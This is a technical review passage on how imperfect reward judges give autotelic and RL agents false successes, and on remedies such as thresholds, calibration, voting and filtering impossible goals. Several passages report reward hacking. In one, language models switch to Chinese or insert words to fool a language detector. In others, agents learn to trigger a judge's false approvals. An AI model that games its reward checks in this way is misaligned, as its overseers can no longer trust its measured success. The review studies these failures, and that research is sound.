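False successes also enter training through hindsight replay. Ordinary hindsight replay replaces the original goal with a random one. IMAGINE is more selective, because random replacements rarely produce a reward. For each stored transition, it checks 40 candidate goals with the judge and, half of the time, picks one that the judge marks as achieved, if it finds one. Colas and colleagues use this method to keep about half of every training batch positive.

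This speeds up learning when the judge is right, but it also means that the agent searches through the judge's verdicts for approvals, including wrong ones. If the 40 candidates have the same mix as the agent's targets, about 12 of them are unachievable (29% of 40). Suppose the judge wrongly approves each of these 1% of the time, independently. The chance of at least one false match is then

1 − 0.99^12 = 11%.

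With a 5% error rate, the chance would be 46%. By comparison, a random swap would lead to a false reward for an unachievable goal about 0.3% of the time (0.29 × 0.01).

Fewer of these false matches reach the policy when more candidates truly match the transition. If two other candidates truly match and the agent picks at random from all the matches, with equal probability, it will choose a false one about 4% of the time. If no candidate truly matches, any match it finds is false. So the search does the most harm in transitions where the agent has achieved little, since these have few true matches.

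The assumption that the judge's errors are independent is doubtful. When the agent waters a red lion, the judge might approve "grow red lamp", "grow red door" and "grow red sofa" together, while a scene in which nothing grows might produce no errors. At the same average error rate, fewer transitions would then have any false match, but those transitions would have several. Replay would keep pairing furniture goals with the same kind of event.

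There would also be many such events to choose from, because replay pairs candidate goals with transitions from all of the agent's experience, including the many episodes in which it set out to grow an animal and succeeded. The agent could therefore learn from the judge's rewards that watering a lion is the way to grow a lamp before it has ever tried to grow one. Colas and colleagues report no measurements of false matches in replay, so all of this depends on an error rate that nobody has published for IMAGINE.

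### Keeping the shortest sequence

LMA3 learns more simply, so it is easier to trace the effect of a single false success. It acts in a text-based kitchen that starts every episode in the same state. After each episode, a language model lists goals the agent achieved and the step at which it achieved each. The agent stores the actions up to that step under the name of the goal. If it already has a sequence for that goal, it keeps only the shorter one.

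Keeping the shortest successful sequence is sensible when the successes are real. The kitchen is deterministic, so a sequence that worked once will work again, and a shorter one leaves out needless steps. But a false success is often short because the agent hasn't finished the task. Suppose the agent has learned to slice parsley in five actions: open the fridge, take the parsley, open the cupboard, take the knife and slice. In a later episode it opens the fridge, takes the parsley and puts it on the counter, and the language model describes this as slicing the parsley. This three-action sequence replaces the correct one. If the agent later slices the parsley properly in five actions, it will discard that sequence because it is longer.

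A wrong timestamp can have the same effect. If the agent slices the parsley but the language model marks the success one step too early, the stored sequence ends before the cut.

LMA3 has some protection because the judge checks each description before the agent counts the goal as achieved. A false entry therefore needs two mistakes, one in the description and one in the check. If its errors were independent, a judge with a 9% false-positive rate would pass at least one of ten short false descriptions of the same goal about 61% of the time. The errors may well not be independent, since the same language model writes and checks the descriptions.

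The swap probably wouldn't show up in the agent's own success rate. Repeating the three actions produces the same trajectory, and a judge that approved it once is likely to approve it again. The mistake can also spread into larger tasks. LMA3's goal generator combines two to four subgoals that the agent has supposedly mastered into a new goal, and the agent runs their stored sequences one after another. If each stored sequence had an independent 9% chance of being wrong, a chain of four would contain at least one wrong sequence about 31% of the time.

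How often LMA3 lost a correct sequence in this way is unknown, but one result suggests that the damage was limited. Colas and colleagues used a hand-coded checker to search all the sequences stored by trained LMA3 agents, without letting the agents practise further. They found working sequences for about 98% of 69 test goals, such as picking up, cutting or cooking a particular object. But some of these sequences may have been stored under the name of another goal, so the search can't show how many goals had a wrong sequence attached to them.

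### Are false successes worse than missed ones?

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang and colleagues tested the effects of wrong rewards by building simulated judges with known faults. The agent had to get through three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and leave by a particular door. The judges read the agent's position from the game's internal state and rewarded it for following written instructions. A perfect judge rewarded only the right positions in the right order. A second judge also gave small rewards for coming within a certain distance of those positions. A third rewarded the right positions in any order.

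Most of the agents also received a novelty bonus, a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The learning score is the area under the curve of total reward during training, so higher values mean faster learning.

| Extra rewards | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | All runs failed | 0% |
| Perfect judge | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and perfect judge | 0.608 | 100% |
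| Novelty bonus and near-miss judge | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty bonus and judge that ignores order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Both faulty judges left the agent worse off than having no judge. With the near-miss judge, the agent fell off cliffs more often, because a falling agent could pass close enough to a target to earn a reward. With the judge that ignored order, it kept trying to follow the last instruction, "walk left to the door", although it didn't have the key. It could have earned the maximum reward by completing every step, but it kept to the one it could already do. An agent that waters a lion to grow a lamp would be similarly stuck, but would have no better option to discover.

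Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only a novelty bonus as one whose judge misses every success, and by that measure missing every success (0.550) did far less harm than approving near misses (0.183). The comparison is fair for this agent, but it depends on the novelty bonus, which was enough to solve the task alone. Without the bonus, the agent always succeeded with a perfect judge and never succeeded without a judge, which is equivalent to having one that misses every success. IMAGINE is closer to the agent without the bonus because all of its reward comes from the judge.

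In another experiment, Huang and colleagues varied the amount of error in two simulated judges. One judge withheld a certain percentage of the rewards for completing instructions. The other gave all of those rewards but added a one-off reward of 0.1 at random-looking locations covering the same percentage of the map. The added rewards lowered the final score more than the missing ones did. Scattered false rewards can therefore do a lot of damage even if they are small, but the experiment didn't compare equal numbers of errors, because there are many more locations in 10% of a map than instructions in 10% of a list.

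*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* makes a better-matched comparison, though in language-model training. With total noise held equal, noise that was mostly false positives did much more harm than noise that was mostly false negatives. An experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* suggests a reason. Its checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it missed nearly all correct answers. This only delayed learning, because the models found ways to earn rewards. A Qwen model switched to Chinese, and an OLMo model inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. A model whose successes are missed keeps searching until something earns a reward, but a false success can end the search too early.

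Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which treats the judge's reward as an estimate of how much future reward the agent can get from a given state. If no estimate is too high, they can bound the resulting loss using only the states along the best route. If some are too high, the bound also depends on the states the agent visits, and the agent may keep returning to the overrated ones. Huang and colleagues couldn't derive a simple bound for this case. That doesn't prove the loss is larger, so the argument explains their results better than it confirms them. It applies neatly to impossible goals because the true value of every state is zero for such goals. The judge can only overestimate, so every error is a false success.

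The paper's results with real judges are harder to interpret. In the survival game Crafter, one fine-tuned judge had 98% precision on validation data, yet the agent scored 10.8 with its rewards and 16.8 without them. Huang and colleagues blame false positives, which become common when the agent meets situations unlike the validation data. This fits the calculation above, in which precision drops as real successes become rarer. But the agent also had to follow a fixed list of instructions that didn't cover, for example, what to do when zombies attacked, and they acknowledge that this list hindered the agent. They also note that their tasks had extremely sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

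### When an imperfect judge did little harm

Other agents have learned well from imperfect judges. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents entirely on rewards from CLIP models that had not been fine-tuned for the task. The agents had to find, lift or move objects in a simulated house, or open apps on an Android device. The researchers also recorded the true reward, which the agents never received. Judged and true reward rose together, but a gap persisted because the judge made mistakes. Within the training budget, the researchers saw no reward hacking, which they define as true reward falling while judged reward keeps rising.

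Several differences could explain why these agents did better than those in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. Their goals were fairly short, while the instructions for Montezuma's Revenge ran to 97 steps. The judge compared each goal with other possible goals instead of relying only on that goal's similarity score. The episode also ended as soon as the judge reported success, so a false success could earn the agent only one reward. In the experiments with real judges in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, the agent could keep collecting partial rewards for an instruction until they reached a cap. When Baumli and colleagues increased the judge's size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, its verdicts also became more accurate and the agents earned more true reward.

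Baumli and colleagues used only goals they knew to be achievable, so their result doesn't extend to impossible goals such as growing a lamp. Their definition of reward hacking wouldn't cover the problem either, because it requires the true reward to fall. On an impossible goal the true reward is always zero, even if the judge eventually approves every attempt.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that certain errors in a reward model are harmless or even helpful for policy-gradient training, a standard method that makes rewarded outputs more likely. In tests on language models, the paper compared two ways of scoring a reward model. One counted all wrong rankings equally, and the other weighted them by the harm they were expected to do. The weighted scores usually predicted the trained language model's performance better, although the correlation could still be weak.

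The same probably holds for IMAGINE, where lessons clearly carry over between goals. In the low-coverage runs, agents did about as well on plant goals they hadn't imagined as on those they had, and better on both than agents without imagination. So the effect of a false success on "grow red lamp" could depend on what the agent did to earn it. Rewarding the agent for bringing water to the lamp would strengthen a habit that also makes trees grow, whereas rewarding it for watering the lion would teach it to ignore the noun in the sentence, which would hurt it on every goal that names a particular object.

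## Which changes to the judge reduce false successes?

Most judges compute a score before they give a verdict, so the easiest way to reduce false successes is to require a higher score. IMAGINE's judge reports success for any score above 0.5. Raising that threshold can turn a reported success into a reported failure but never the reverse, so it removes some false successes and may also miss more real ones. How many real ones it misses depends on how well the scores separate real successes from false ones.

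### A stricter threshold

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback in *VLAW*, using a robot arm that stacks blocks, opens books, wipes a whiteboard, scoops snacks and draws circles. Their judge is Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model that they fine-tuned on labelled recordings of the robot's own attempts. It receives 16 frames of a video and a question about whether the robot completed the instruction. Its yes-or-no answers were too optimistic, so they accepted a video only if the probability the model assigned to "yes" exceeded 0.8. The table compares the two rules on 40 trajectories that they labelled by hand, and its last four rows are calculated from their counts.

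| | Plain yes or no | Probability of "yes" above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 15 | 10 |
| Missed successes | 7 | 12 |
| False successes | 8 | 2 |
| True failures | 10 | 16 |
| False-positive rate | 44% | 11% |
| Recall | 68% | 45% |
| Precision | 65% | 83% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The stricter rule removed six of the eight false successes but also lost five of the fifteen true ones. The judge was right about as often as before (26 of 40 verdicts instead of 25), but most of its errors were now missed successes. Choosing between the rules by F1 would have favored the original, which is the wrong choice for reducing false successes. With only 18 failures in the sample, the stricter rule's measured false-success rate of 11% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 35%.

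To see what the change would do for harder goals, it helps to rewrite the earlier formula for precision as odds, with b for the base rate of real success, t for recall and f for the false-positive rate:

odds that a reported success is real = b / (1 − b) × t / f.

The threshold raised t / f from 1.5 to 4.1. For a goal that the agent achieves once in ten attempts, precision would rise from 15% to 31%, so most reported successes would still be false. For an impossible goal, the threshold would only reduce the number of false rewards, from 44 to 11 per 100 attempts if the measured rates carried over. The experiment doesn't show whether they would, because all five of the robot's tasks are achievable.

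Missed successes did little harm in this setting. Guo and colleagues generated 500 artificial videos per task with a learned simulator and trained the robot to imitate only the ones that the judge accepted, so rejecting a success mainly wasted computing time. However, halving the number of videos noticeably hurt performance on the drawing task. After two rounds, the robot succeeded in 87% of its attempts, compared with 75% for a robot that imitated only its real successes. Guo and colleagues report no robot trained with the looser rule, so it is unknown how much of that improvement came from the threshold.

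Low recall does more harm to an agent that gets all its rewards from the judge. IMAGINE makes about 2.2 attempts per epoch at each achievable imagined goal. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, a judge with 68% recall would first reward a real success after about 67 epochs on average, and a judge with 45% recall after about 100. Hindsight replay would shorten both delays.

### Why a good threshold may fail on impossible goals

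In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang and colleagues set the threshold with a method called conformal prediction. They collect trajectories that really do match their instructions, score them, and choose a threshold that at least 90% of them should pass. With 100 true matches, the threshold would sit near the tenth-lowest score. (The pseudocode in the paper takes the 90th percentile, which would reject nearly all true matches. The recall that the paper reports fits the 10th percentile.)

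This guarantee limits missed successes but can't limit false ones, because the calculation never uses the scores of failures. The table of the paper's validation results shows how much difference this makes when the fine-tuned CLIP and X-CLIP models score stretches of a trajectory.

| Judge | Environment | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Crafter | 97% | 98% |
| CLIP | Montezuma's Revenge | 95% | 88% |
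| CLIP | Minigrid | 98% | 73% |
| X-CLIP | Montezuma's Revenge | 97% | 80% |
| X-CLIP | Crafter | 97% | 21% |
| X-CLIP | Minigrid | 97% | 17% |

Recall hardly varies, by design, while precision ranges from 17% to 98%. The exact values may be unreliable, because the F1 scores printed beside them don't match. Precision of 98% and recall of 97% should give an F1 of 0.98, but the paper reports 0.85.

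An impossible goal makes the gap worse. No scene truly matches it, so the threshold has to be set using other goals, whose failures may look quite different. A typical failure on "grow red lion" is a scene in which nothing red has grown. For "grow red lamp", the failures that matter are scenes in which the agent has watered a red lion. If the judge gives such a scene 0.70, a threshold of 0.8 rejects it. But a judge that ignored the noun completely would score the scene about as highly for "grow red lamp" as for "grow red lion". Any threshold strict enough to reject the false success would then also reject real successes on "grow red lion".

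A researcher could test thresholds directly in Playground by scoring the 56 requests to grow furniture and supplies on stored scenes and counting how many scores exceed each possible threshold. Applying the same thresholds to known goals would show how many real successes each one misses. The scenes would have to include many in which the agent had grown something else, since almost any threshold would look safe on a sample of uneventful ones.

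### Paying once, and paying less for frequent successes

The threshold is one part of a remedy that Huang and colleagues call BiMI, for "binary mutual information". Unlike their original judges, which kept paying partial rewards up to a cap, BiMI pays once, when the score first passes the threshold, and then moves on to the next instruction. It also reduces the reward for instructions that the judge approves often:

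reward = max(A − p, 0),

where A is 1 if the score passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of time steps in the previous round of training at which the judge approved that instruction.

If a judge approved "grow red lamp" in 60% of states, the agent would receive a reward of 0.4 for it, or nothing if the judge approved in every state. A judge that wrongly approved in only 5% of states would still give 0.95, so the discount barely lowers the reward for occasional errors. The discount also lowers the reward for real successes. In Playground, a tree that has grown still counts as having grown in every later state, so an agent that reliably watered a tree halfway through each episode would lose about half of its reward.

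The scores below combine the agent's success rates on all the instructions in an environment. They are for the judge that receives a stretch of the trajectory.

| Source of extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Original judge | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Threshold and single payment | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| Full BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
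| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Novelty bonus and original judge | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| Novelty bonus and full BiMI | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Huang and colleagues report that BiMI improves on the faulty original by an average of 22% for this judge and 67% for one that receives a single frame. Most of the gain comes from Minigrid. Compared with using no judge, the results are more mixed. In Minigrid, BiMI turned a harmful judge into a useful one, but the judge added almost nothing once the agent had a novelty bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI and the novelty bonus together did much better than either alone. In Crafter, the agent would still have done better without the judge. The discount lowered performance in that game, where an agent has to repeat actions such as drinking water to survive.

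Maps of where the agents received rewards suggest that false successes became rarer. Rewards for falling off cliffs in Montezuma's Revenge nearly disappeared. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy may cause more missed successes, but they don't report how often these occurred during training. The threshold and the single reward were also introduced together, so the results can't show which one helped. The experiments didn't test impossible goals, because the instructions came from expert play and an agent could achieve all of them.

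### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the trajectories to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are real successes. A common way to calibrate a model is to convert its probability p into log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), divide by a constant T, and convert back:

calibrated p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

A researcher fits the temperature T on labelled verdicts. If the judge is overconfident, T is above 1 and moves every probability towards one half. With T = 2, a raw probability of 0.80 becomes 0.67, and a verdict needs a raw probability of 0.94 to reach a calibrated 0.80.

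This kind of calibration never changes how the judge ranks trajectories. The raw judge would accept the same trajectories as the calibrated judge at a different threshold, so calibration can't improve the trade-off between false and missed successes. It does make the judge's score interpretable as a probability, which makes it easier to choose a threshold and safer to use the probability as a graded reward.

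A calibrated confidence matches the judge's accuracy only for the mix of goals that supplied the labels. Suppose the judge reports success 100 times with a confidence of 0.8, for 90 achievable goals and 10 impossible ones. If it is right about 80 of the achievable goals, it is perfectly calibrated overall, even though it is wrong about all 10 impossible ones. Fitting a separate temperature T for each kind of goal wouldn't help much. The correct probability of success for an impossible goal is zero whatever the video contains, and a finite T can't lower 0.8 below 0.5. To calibrate those verdicts properly, the judge would need to know that the goal is impossible.

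Calibrating a judge to human labels also reproduces the errors in those labels. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert re-examined 30 apparently high-quality successes from AgentRewardBench, a collection of computer-use trajectories with human labels, and found that 8 were failures. In one, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot and chose one with a phone screenshot. The precision of these success labels was therefore 73%, though the paper calls the 8 in 30 a false-positive rate. If a judge were calibrated to labels of that quality, only about 59% of the trajectories it judged successful with 80% confidence would be real successes (0.8 × 22/30).

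### Training on failures

Thresholds and calibration work with scores the judge already produces. Training on new negative examples can change the scores themselves, so it could train the judge to tell a growing lion from a growing lamp. IMAGINE's training data has no negatives for that distinction.

The agent's own failures are an obvious source of training examples. The most useful measurement of their effect comes from VLAW's learned simulator, which predicts a video of what will happen when the robot carries out given actions. After training on expert demonstrations, the simulator predicted success in 11 of 20 clips where the real robot had failed. Guo and colleagues then added recordings of the robot's own attempts, many of them failures, and the count dropped to 1 of 20, while the number of real successes the simulator missed rose from 2 to 4 of 30. This is a far better trade-off than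 changing the judge's threshold produced, but the recordings also provided more data on the same tasks, so the failures may not explain all of the improvement. The result is also for a simulator rather than a judge, and Guo and colleagues don't give error rates for their judge before and after it trained on the same kind of recordings.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, used the agent's failures to correct a judge during training. The judge compared camera images with an instruction, using a vision-language model built for robotics. Its rewards could be badly misleading. An agent with the instruction to open a door moved its gripper to where the gripper would end up after opening the door, without ever touching the handle. Fu and colleagues left the large model unchanged and trained two small networks on top of it with a ranking loss:

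loss = max(0, r(failure) − r(success) + δ).

Here r is the judge's reward for an image, and the loss is zero once images from successful attempts score at least δ higher than images from failed ones. A similar term trains the judge to score later images in a successful attempt higher than earlier ones.

The tests used ten simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each. Every agent below also received the true reward for completing the task. In the last three rows, the agent alternated control of the robot with a second agent that didn't use the judge's rewards, which helped the first agent recover when it got stuck because of false rewards.

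| Agent | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| True reward only | 37% |
| Uncorrected judge | 28% |
| Uncorrected judge and second agent | 54% |
| Corrected judge and second agent | 70% |
| The same, with a picture of the goal | 76% |

The correction itself raised the agents' success rate by 16 percentage points, or by 22 with the picture. Fu and colleagues did not measure the judge's errors, so we do not know how many real successes the correction caused the judge to miss.

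An autotelic agent would struggle to copy this method. It relies on the environment's true reward to sort attempts into successes and failures, and nobody provides one for imagined goals. It also needs at least one success, which is unavailable for an impossible goal. Before the first success, the version that uses a picture ranks failures by how closely they match the picture, so for "grow red lamp" it would train the judge to rank the most convincing failure highest. Fu and colleagues didn't test impossible goals, but two of their tasks were close to impossible in practice. Every method scored 0% on inserting a peg and on picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, probably because the agents found few or no successes to learn from.

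### Labelling imagined goals as failures

IMAGINE could get negatives without a true reward by labeling every imagined goal a failure in every scene. As with "grow red living_thing", some of those labels would be wrong, and even a few could do a lot of damage. If the agent grew a plant in 5% of scenes, 95% of the labels for "grow any plant" would be correct, but the other 5% would mark every real success as a failure. With no positive labels for that sentence, the judge would fit the data best by always rejecting it.

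The agent would then probably lose much of what it gains from imagination. The labels would also conflict with the partner's descriptions. A scene where a red tree has grown is a positive example of "grow any red thing", but the judge would have to learn it as a negative example of "grow red tree".

A standard correction for incomplete labels divides the judge's score by c, the estimated share of real successes that receive a label. If the partner described half of the real successes, a score of 0.4 would become 0.8. This doesn't solve the problem, because c is zero for a goal that the partner never describes, which leaves the correction undefined.

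Labeling a goal as negative for a particular scene is safer than labeling it as negative for every scene. If the agent has watered a red lion, for example, changing the true description "grow red lion" to "grow red lamp" produces a false description of that scene. Training the judge on this negative example teaches it that a growing lion doesn't satisfy a request about a lamp. The same method can label "grow red tree" as negative for this scene but not for a later one in which a tree has grown, so it needn't suppress achievable goals.

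However, the swap has to account for what the words mean. "Grow red living_thing" is true of the lion, so a program that swapped nouns at random would label some true descriptions as false. Even "grow red tree" would be mislabeled if the agent had grown a red tree in the same episode. IMAGINE's word-swapping rule doesn't include the knowledge that lions are living things and not lamps, so someone has to supply it.

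Training the judge on mismatched pairs doesn't always prevent false successes either. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP and X-CLIP, they included altered pairs similar to those in their later tests as hard negatives, and the models still did badly on those tests. The models may have had too little data in Montezuma's Revenge, which supplied only about 300 training pairs, but Crafter and Minigrid supplied 80,000 each. Huang and colleagues report no version trained without the altered pairs, so these may have helped somewhat. The alterations also started from achievable instructions, and none was designed to make an instruction impossible.

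### More reasoning and better evidence

A developer can also ask a pretrained judge to reason before it answers. *OSReward* (2026), which evaluates judges for agents that operate computers, compared models with and without explicit reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy in every pair, but only by 2.8 percentage points for the weakest judge and 0.4 for the strongest. Accuracy counts both false successes and false failures, so these figures don't show how many false successes the reasoning prevented.

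The evidence a judge receives may matter more. On trajectories from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, 88% of the errors made by eight judges were false successes. On trajectories longer than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. *OSReward* attributes this to judges receiving only the last five screenshots, which can't confirm that an agent completed a long task. Better reasoning can't recover a step the judge never saw. *OSReward* breaks down the results by application and trajectory length, so it gives no separate rate for impossible tasks.

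Better evidence would help IMAGINE less, because its judge already receives each object's change in size, which is enough to rule out success when a lamp hasn't grown.

### A second opinion

LMA3, the agent in the text-based kitchen, already checks its own descriptions. After the language model lists up to ten achieved goals, it receives the trajectory and the list in a second prompt and identifies which goals the agent really achieved. Colas and colleagues added this step because the first answer might contain hallucinations.

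The benefit of the check depends on whether the model repeats its first answer's mistakes in its second. Suppose 20 of 100 descriptions are false. With the judge's estimated recall of 91% and false-positive rate of 9%, the check would pass about 73 true descriptions and 2 false ones, reducing the false share from 20% to about 2%. It would also reject about seven true descriptions. But if the model approved half of its own mistakes, 10 false descriptions would pass, and the false share would be 12%.

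Colas and colleagues don't report which of these is closer to the truth. Their three ablations (versions of the agent with parts removed) all keep the check. All three remove the more elaborate examples from the prompt that asks for descriptions. One removes nothing else, another also removes the goal generator, and the third also removes the step-by-step reasoning. The hand-labelled trajectories behind the 9% estimate aren't separated into impossible and achievable goals.

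Voting extends the idea. The agent asks for several verdicts on the same episode and accepts a success only if most of them agree. With three independent verdicts and LMA3's rates, the chance that at least two wrongly approve a failure is

3 × 0.09² × 0.91 + 0.09³ = 2.3%.

The right half of the table instead covers the case where two thirds of the errors come from trajectories that make every verdict wrong in the same way.

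| Rule | Independent errors: false-positive rate | Independent errors: recall | Shared errors: false-positive rate | Shared errors: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 9% | 91% | 9% | 91% |
| Two of three | 2.3% | 98% | 6.3% | 94% |
| All three | 0.1% | 75% | 6.0% | 85% |

If the errors are independent, a majority vote reduces both false positives and false negatives, which changing the threshold can't do. If the errors are mostly shared, the false-positive rate can't fall below 6% however many verdicts the agent collects. The OSWorld results suggest that errors may be shared, since the mistakes of eight judges were heavily skewed towards false successes. This is weak evidence, because the judges may have erred on different trajectories, and a benchmark with many failed attempts gives judges more chances to report false successes.

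IMAGINE's judge always gives the same verdict on the same input, so a vote would require several separately trained judges. They might disagree about a phrase like "grasp red blue thing", and that disagreement could also be a reason to reject the goal. But they would all have the same gap in their training data for "grow red lamp", so they might all make the same mistake.

Voting can even add false successes. A majority vote raises approval rates that are above one half and lowers those that are below it. If each judge approved 70% of the scenes in which a lion had grown, a majority of three independent judges would approve 78% of them. An agent that had learned to water the lion would then receive its false reward more often.

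## Can an agent discard impossible goals before practising them?

Even with a perfect judge, an IMAGINE agent would use about 29% of its episodes on goals it can't achieve. To recover those episodes, it would have to recognise such goals in advance or give up on them after a few attempts. IMAGINE does neither, and it adds every new sentence its word-swapping rule produces to the set of goals to practise.

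### Dropping goals on which judges disagree

In the supplement to the IMAGINE paper, Colas and colleagues propose a filter for imagined goals as future work. The agent would train several judges, apply them all to the same stored trajectories and measure how often their verdicts on each goal agree. It would then drop the goals with low agreement. This differs from voting, which combines several judges' verdicts on a single episode into one.

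The idea is that separately trained reward functions should interpret a sensible new sentence the same way, because its meaning follows from sentences they were trained on. They are more likely to disagree about a phrase like "grasp red blue thing".

Suppose three judges each assess the same 100 stored final states. The agent is holding something red in 10 of them and something blue in another 10. In 10 more, something red has grown (a tree in five states and a lion in the other five). Nothing relevant has happened in the remaining 70. The table shows how many states each judge might approve.

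| Goal | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | States with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grow red tree | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| grasp red blue thing | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| grow red lamp, no judge errs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| grow red lamp, one judge ignores the noun | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| grow red lamp, every judge ignores the noun | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

For "grasp red blue thing", judge A ignores "red", judge B accepts either colour and judge C rejects everything. A filter that drops any goal with more than 5% disagreement would remove this phrase and keep "grow red tree", as intended. But it would remove "grow red lamp" only if the judges made different mistakes. If they all correctly rejected the goal, the agent would keep it and waste episodes on it. If they all made the same mistake, the agent would also get false rewards. As with voting, a shared mistake is plausible because the judges have the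 same gap in their training data.

Disagreement is therefore a sign of unclear meaning, not impossibility. "Grow red lamp" has a clear meaning, since anyone could recognise a lamp that had grown. Colas and colleagues define a meaningful goal as one that the agent can interpret with its reward function and learn directed behaviour from. They describe growing furniture as meaningful to humans. By that standard, the filter should keep the goal.

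So the filter could bring IMAGINE only a limited benefit. If it removed all 12 contradictory phrases and all 12 odd place phrases, 112 imagined goals would remain, half of them requests to grow furniture or supplies. The share of episodes lost to unachievable goals would fall only from 29% to 25%. Colas and colleagues expect a much larger benefit because, in their comparison of goal generators, adding random strings of words removed the significant gain from imagination. The filter might well catch random strings, so it would probably be more useful with a worse generator.

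Filtering out goals on which judges disagree could also discard achievable ones. In a preliminary study, Colas and colleagues trained judges on 50,000 stored trajectories and measured their F1 on the withheld test goals. The average was 0.64 (standard deviation 0.22), compared with 0.98 (0.02) on described goals. If the larger spread comes from differences between training runs, as elsewhere in the paper, separately trained judges must disagree fairly often about achievable goals. Some of that disagreement probably concerns the "flower" goals, which IMAGINE never generates, but these goals are unlikely to account for all of it.

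The choice of stored states also matters, because most states are failures for any given goal, so judges that reject nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. Counting only the states that at least one judge approves would avoid this, but it gives no score for a goal that no judge ever approves. The agent could drop those goals too, which would remove a lamp goal that every judge correctly rejects, but also any achievable goal that the agent hadn't yet achieved.

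### Dropping goals that show no progress

A different approach is to let the agent try a goal and track whether it improves. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, note that people can combine words to define many unfeasible goals, and that an agent must avoid putting too much effort into them. They list learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a goal, as one measure for selecting goals. An agent that prefers goals with high progress moves away from those it has mastered and those it always fails.

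Colas and colleagues suggest this for IMAGINE, with the agent measuring its progress through its own reward function. The measured success rate then depends on the judge's errors. With p for the true success rate, t for the judge's recall and f for its false-positive rate on the agent's attempts,

measured success = p × t + (1 − p) × f.

For an impossible goal, p is always zero, so measured success equals f and any measured progress is a change in f. The table gives invented success rates over four periods of training.

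| Goal | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grow red tree | 5% | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| grow any lamp, never approved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| grow any lamp, random errors | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| grow any lamp, errors the agent learns to trigger | 5% | 20% | 55% | 60% |

Learning progress handles the second and third rows correctly, because neither success rate changes. It fails in the fourth row, where measured success on the lamp goal rises by 35 percentage points between periods 2 and 3. That is nearly as much as on the tree goal, so the agent practises both. This is the harmful case described earlier, in which the agent learns to water an animal or a plant when its goal is to grow a lamp. Selecting goals by progress gives the agent more practice on the lamp goal while it is learning this behaviour.

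The damage is limited because measured success should level off near 63%, the approximate share of "grow any lamp" scenes that contain an animal or a plant. Progress then falls to zero and the agent moves on, although its policy has already learned the wrong behaviour. An agent that prefers goals of intermediate difficulty would do worse, because it would keep favouring a goal whose success rate stayed near 60%. The ScienceWorld agent in *A Song of Ice and Fire* performed better when it chose sequences of goals by intermediate success, but its success signal was an exact text match, which made false successes of this kind unlikely.

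Random errors are more harmful than the third row suggests, because the agent has to estimate success from a limited number of attempts. Suppose the judge wrongly approves a random 9% of attempts and the agent compares its last 50 attempts with the 50 before them. The two rates would typically differ by about 5 percentage points by chance. Agents often measure progress as the absolute change, so that they also return to goals they are forgetting, and chance rises and falls then both count as progress. If the agent chose goals in proportion to absolute progress, IMAGINE's 56 requests to grow furniture and supplies would together get as much practice as eight or nine goals that were each really improving by 30 points, while a goal that the judge never approved would get none.

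Retraining the judge could have a similar effect. An update might change how often the judge approves "grow red lamp" even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same, and the agent would record that change as progress.

### Learning which goals are hopeless

The best test of learning progress against impossible goals is MAGELLAN, the method that Gaven and colleagues tried in Little-Zoo. They trained a small language model, Flan-T5, to act in the environment and a second version of it to predict the agent's success. The predictor receives the goal and a description of the scene, and outputs a probability of success. It learns from the outcomes of the 5,000 most recent episodes. Gaven and colleagues also keep 100 earlier copies of its weights, and compute progress as

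|current predicted success − success predicted by the oldest copy|.

Because the predictor generalises, a failure to grow a desk can lower its estimate for growing a bed before the agent has tried to grow one. Generalising matters because the agent had 25,000 goals and 500,000 episodes. It spread a fifth of those episodes evenly across the goals, which gave each goal about four such attempts, too few for a method that tracked each goal separately to learn much.

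Of these goals, 80% were impossible. The main text implies the same share for the full goal space, but according to an appendix that share was 92%, and Gaven and colleagues lowered it to 80% because random exploration was too slow to find learnable goals. Among the methods that didn't use expert-defined groups of goals, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in every category of achievable goal. Agents that chose goals evenly, or tracked progress on each goal separately, didn't.

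The predictor also seemed to learn why goals were impossible. In a two-dimensional map of its internal representations, impossible goals clustered by what the scene lacked, such as water or a plant.

The agent still wasted about 16% of all episodes on impossible goals after its predictor had learned to avoid them, because it explored by choosing evenly among goals, four fifths of which were impossible. Gaven and colleagues also tested an agent that explored by choosing evenly among five expert-defined groups, one of which held all the impossible goals. This agent would have spent only about 4% of its episodes exploring impossible goals, and it learned faster.

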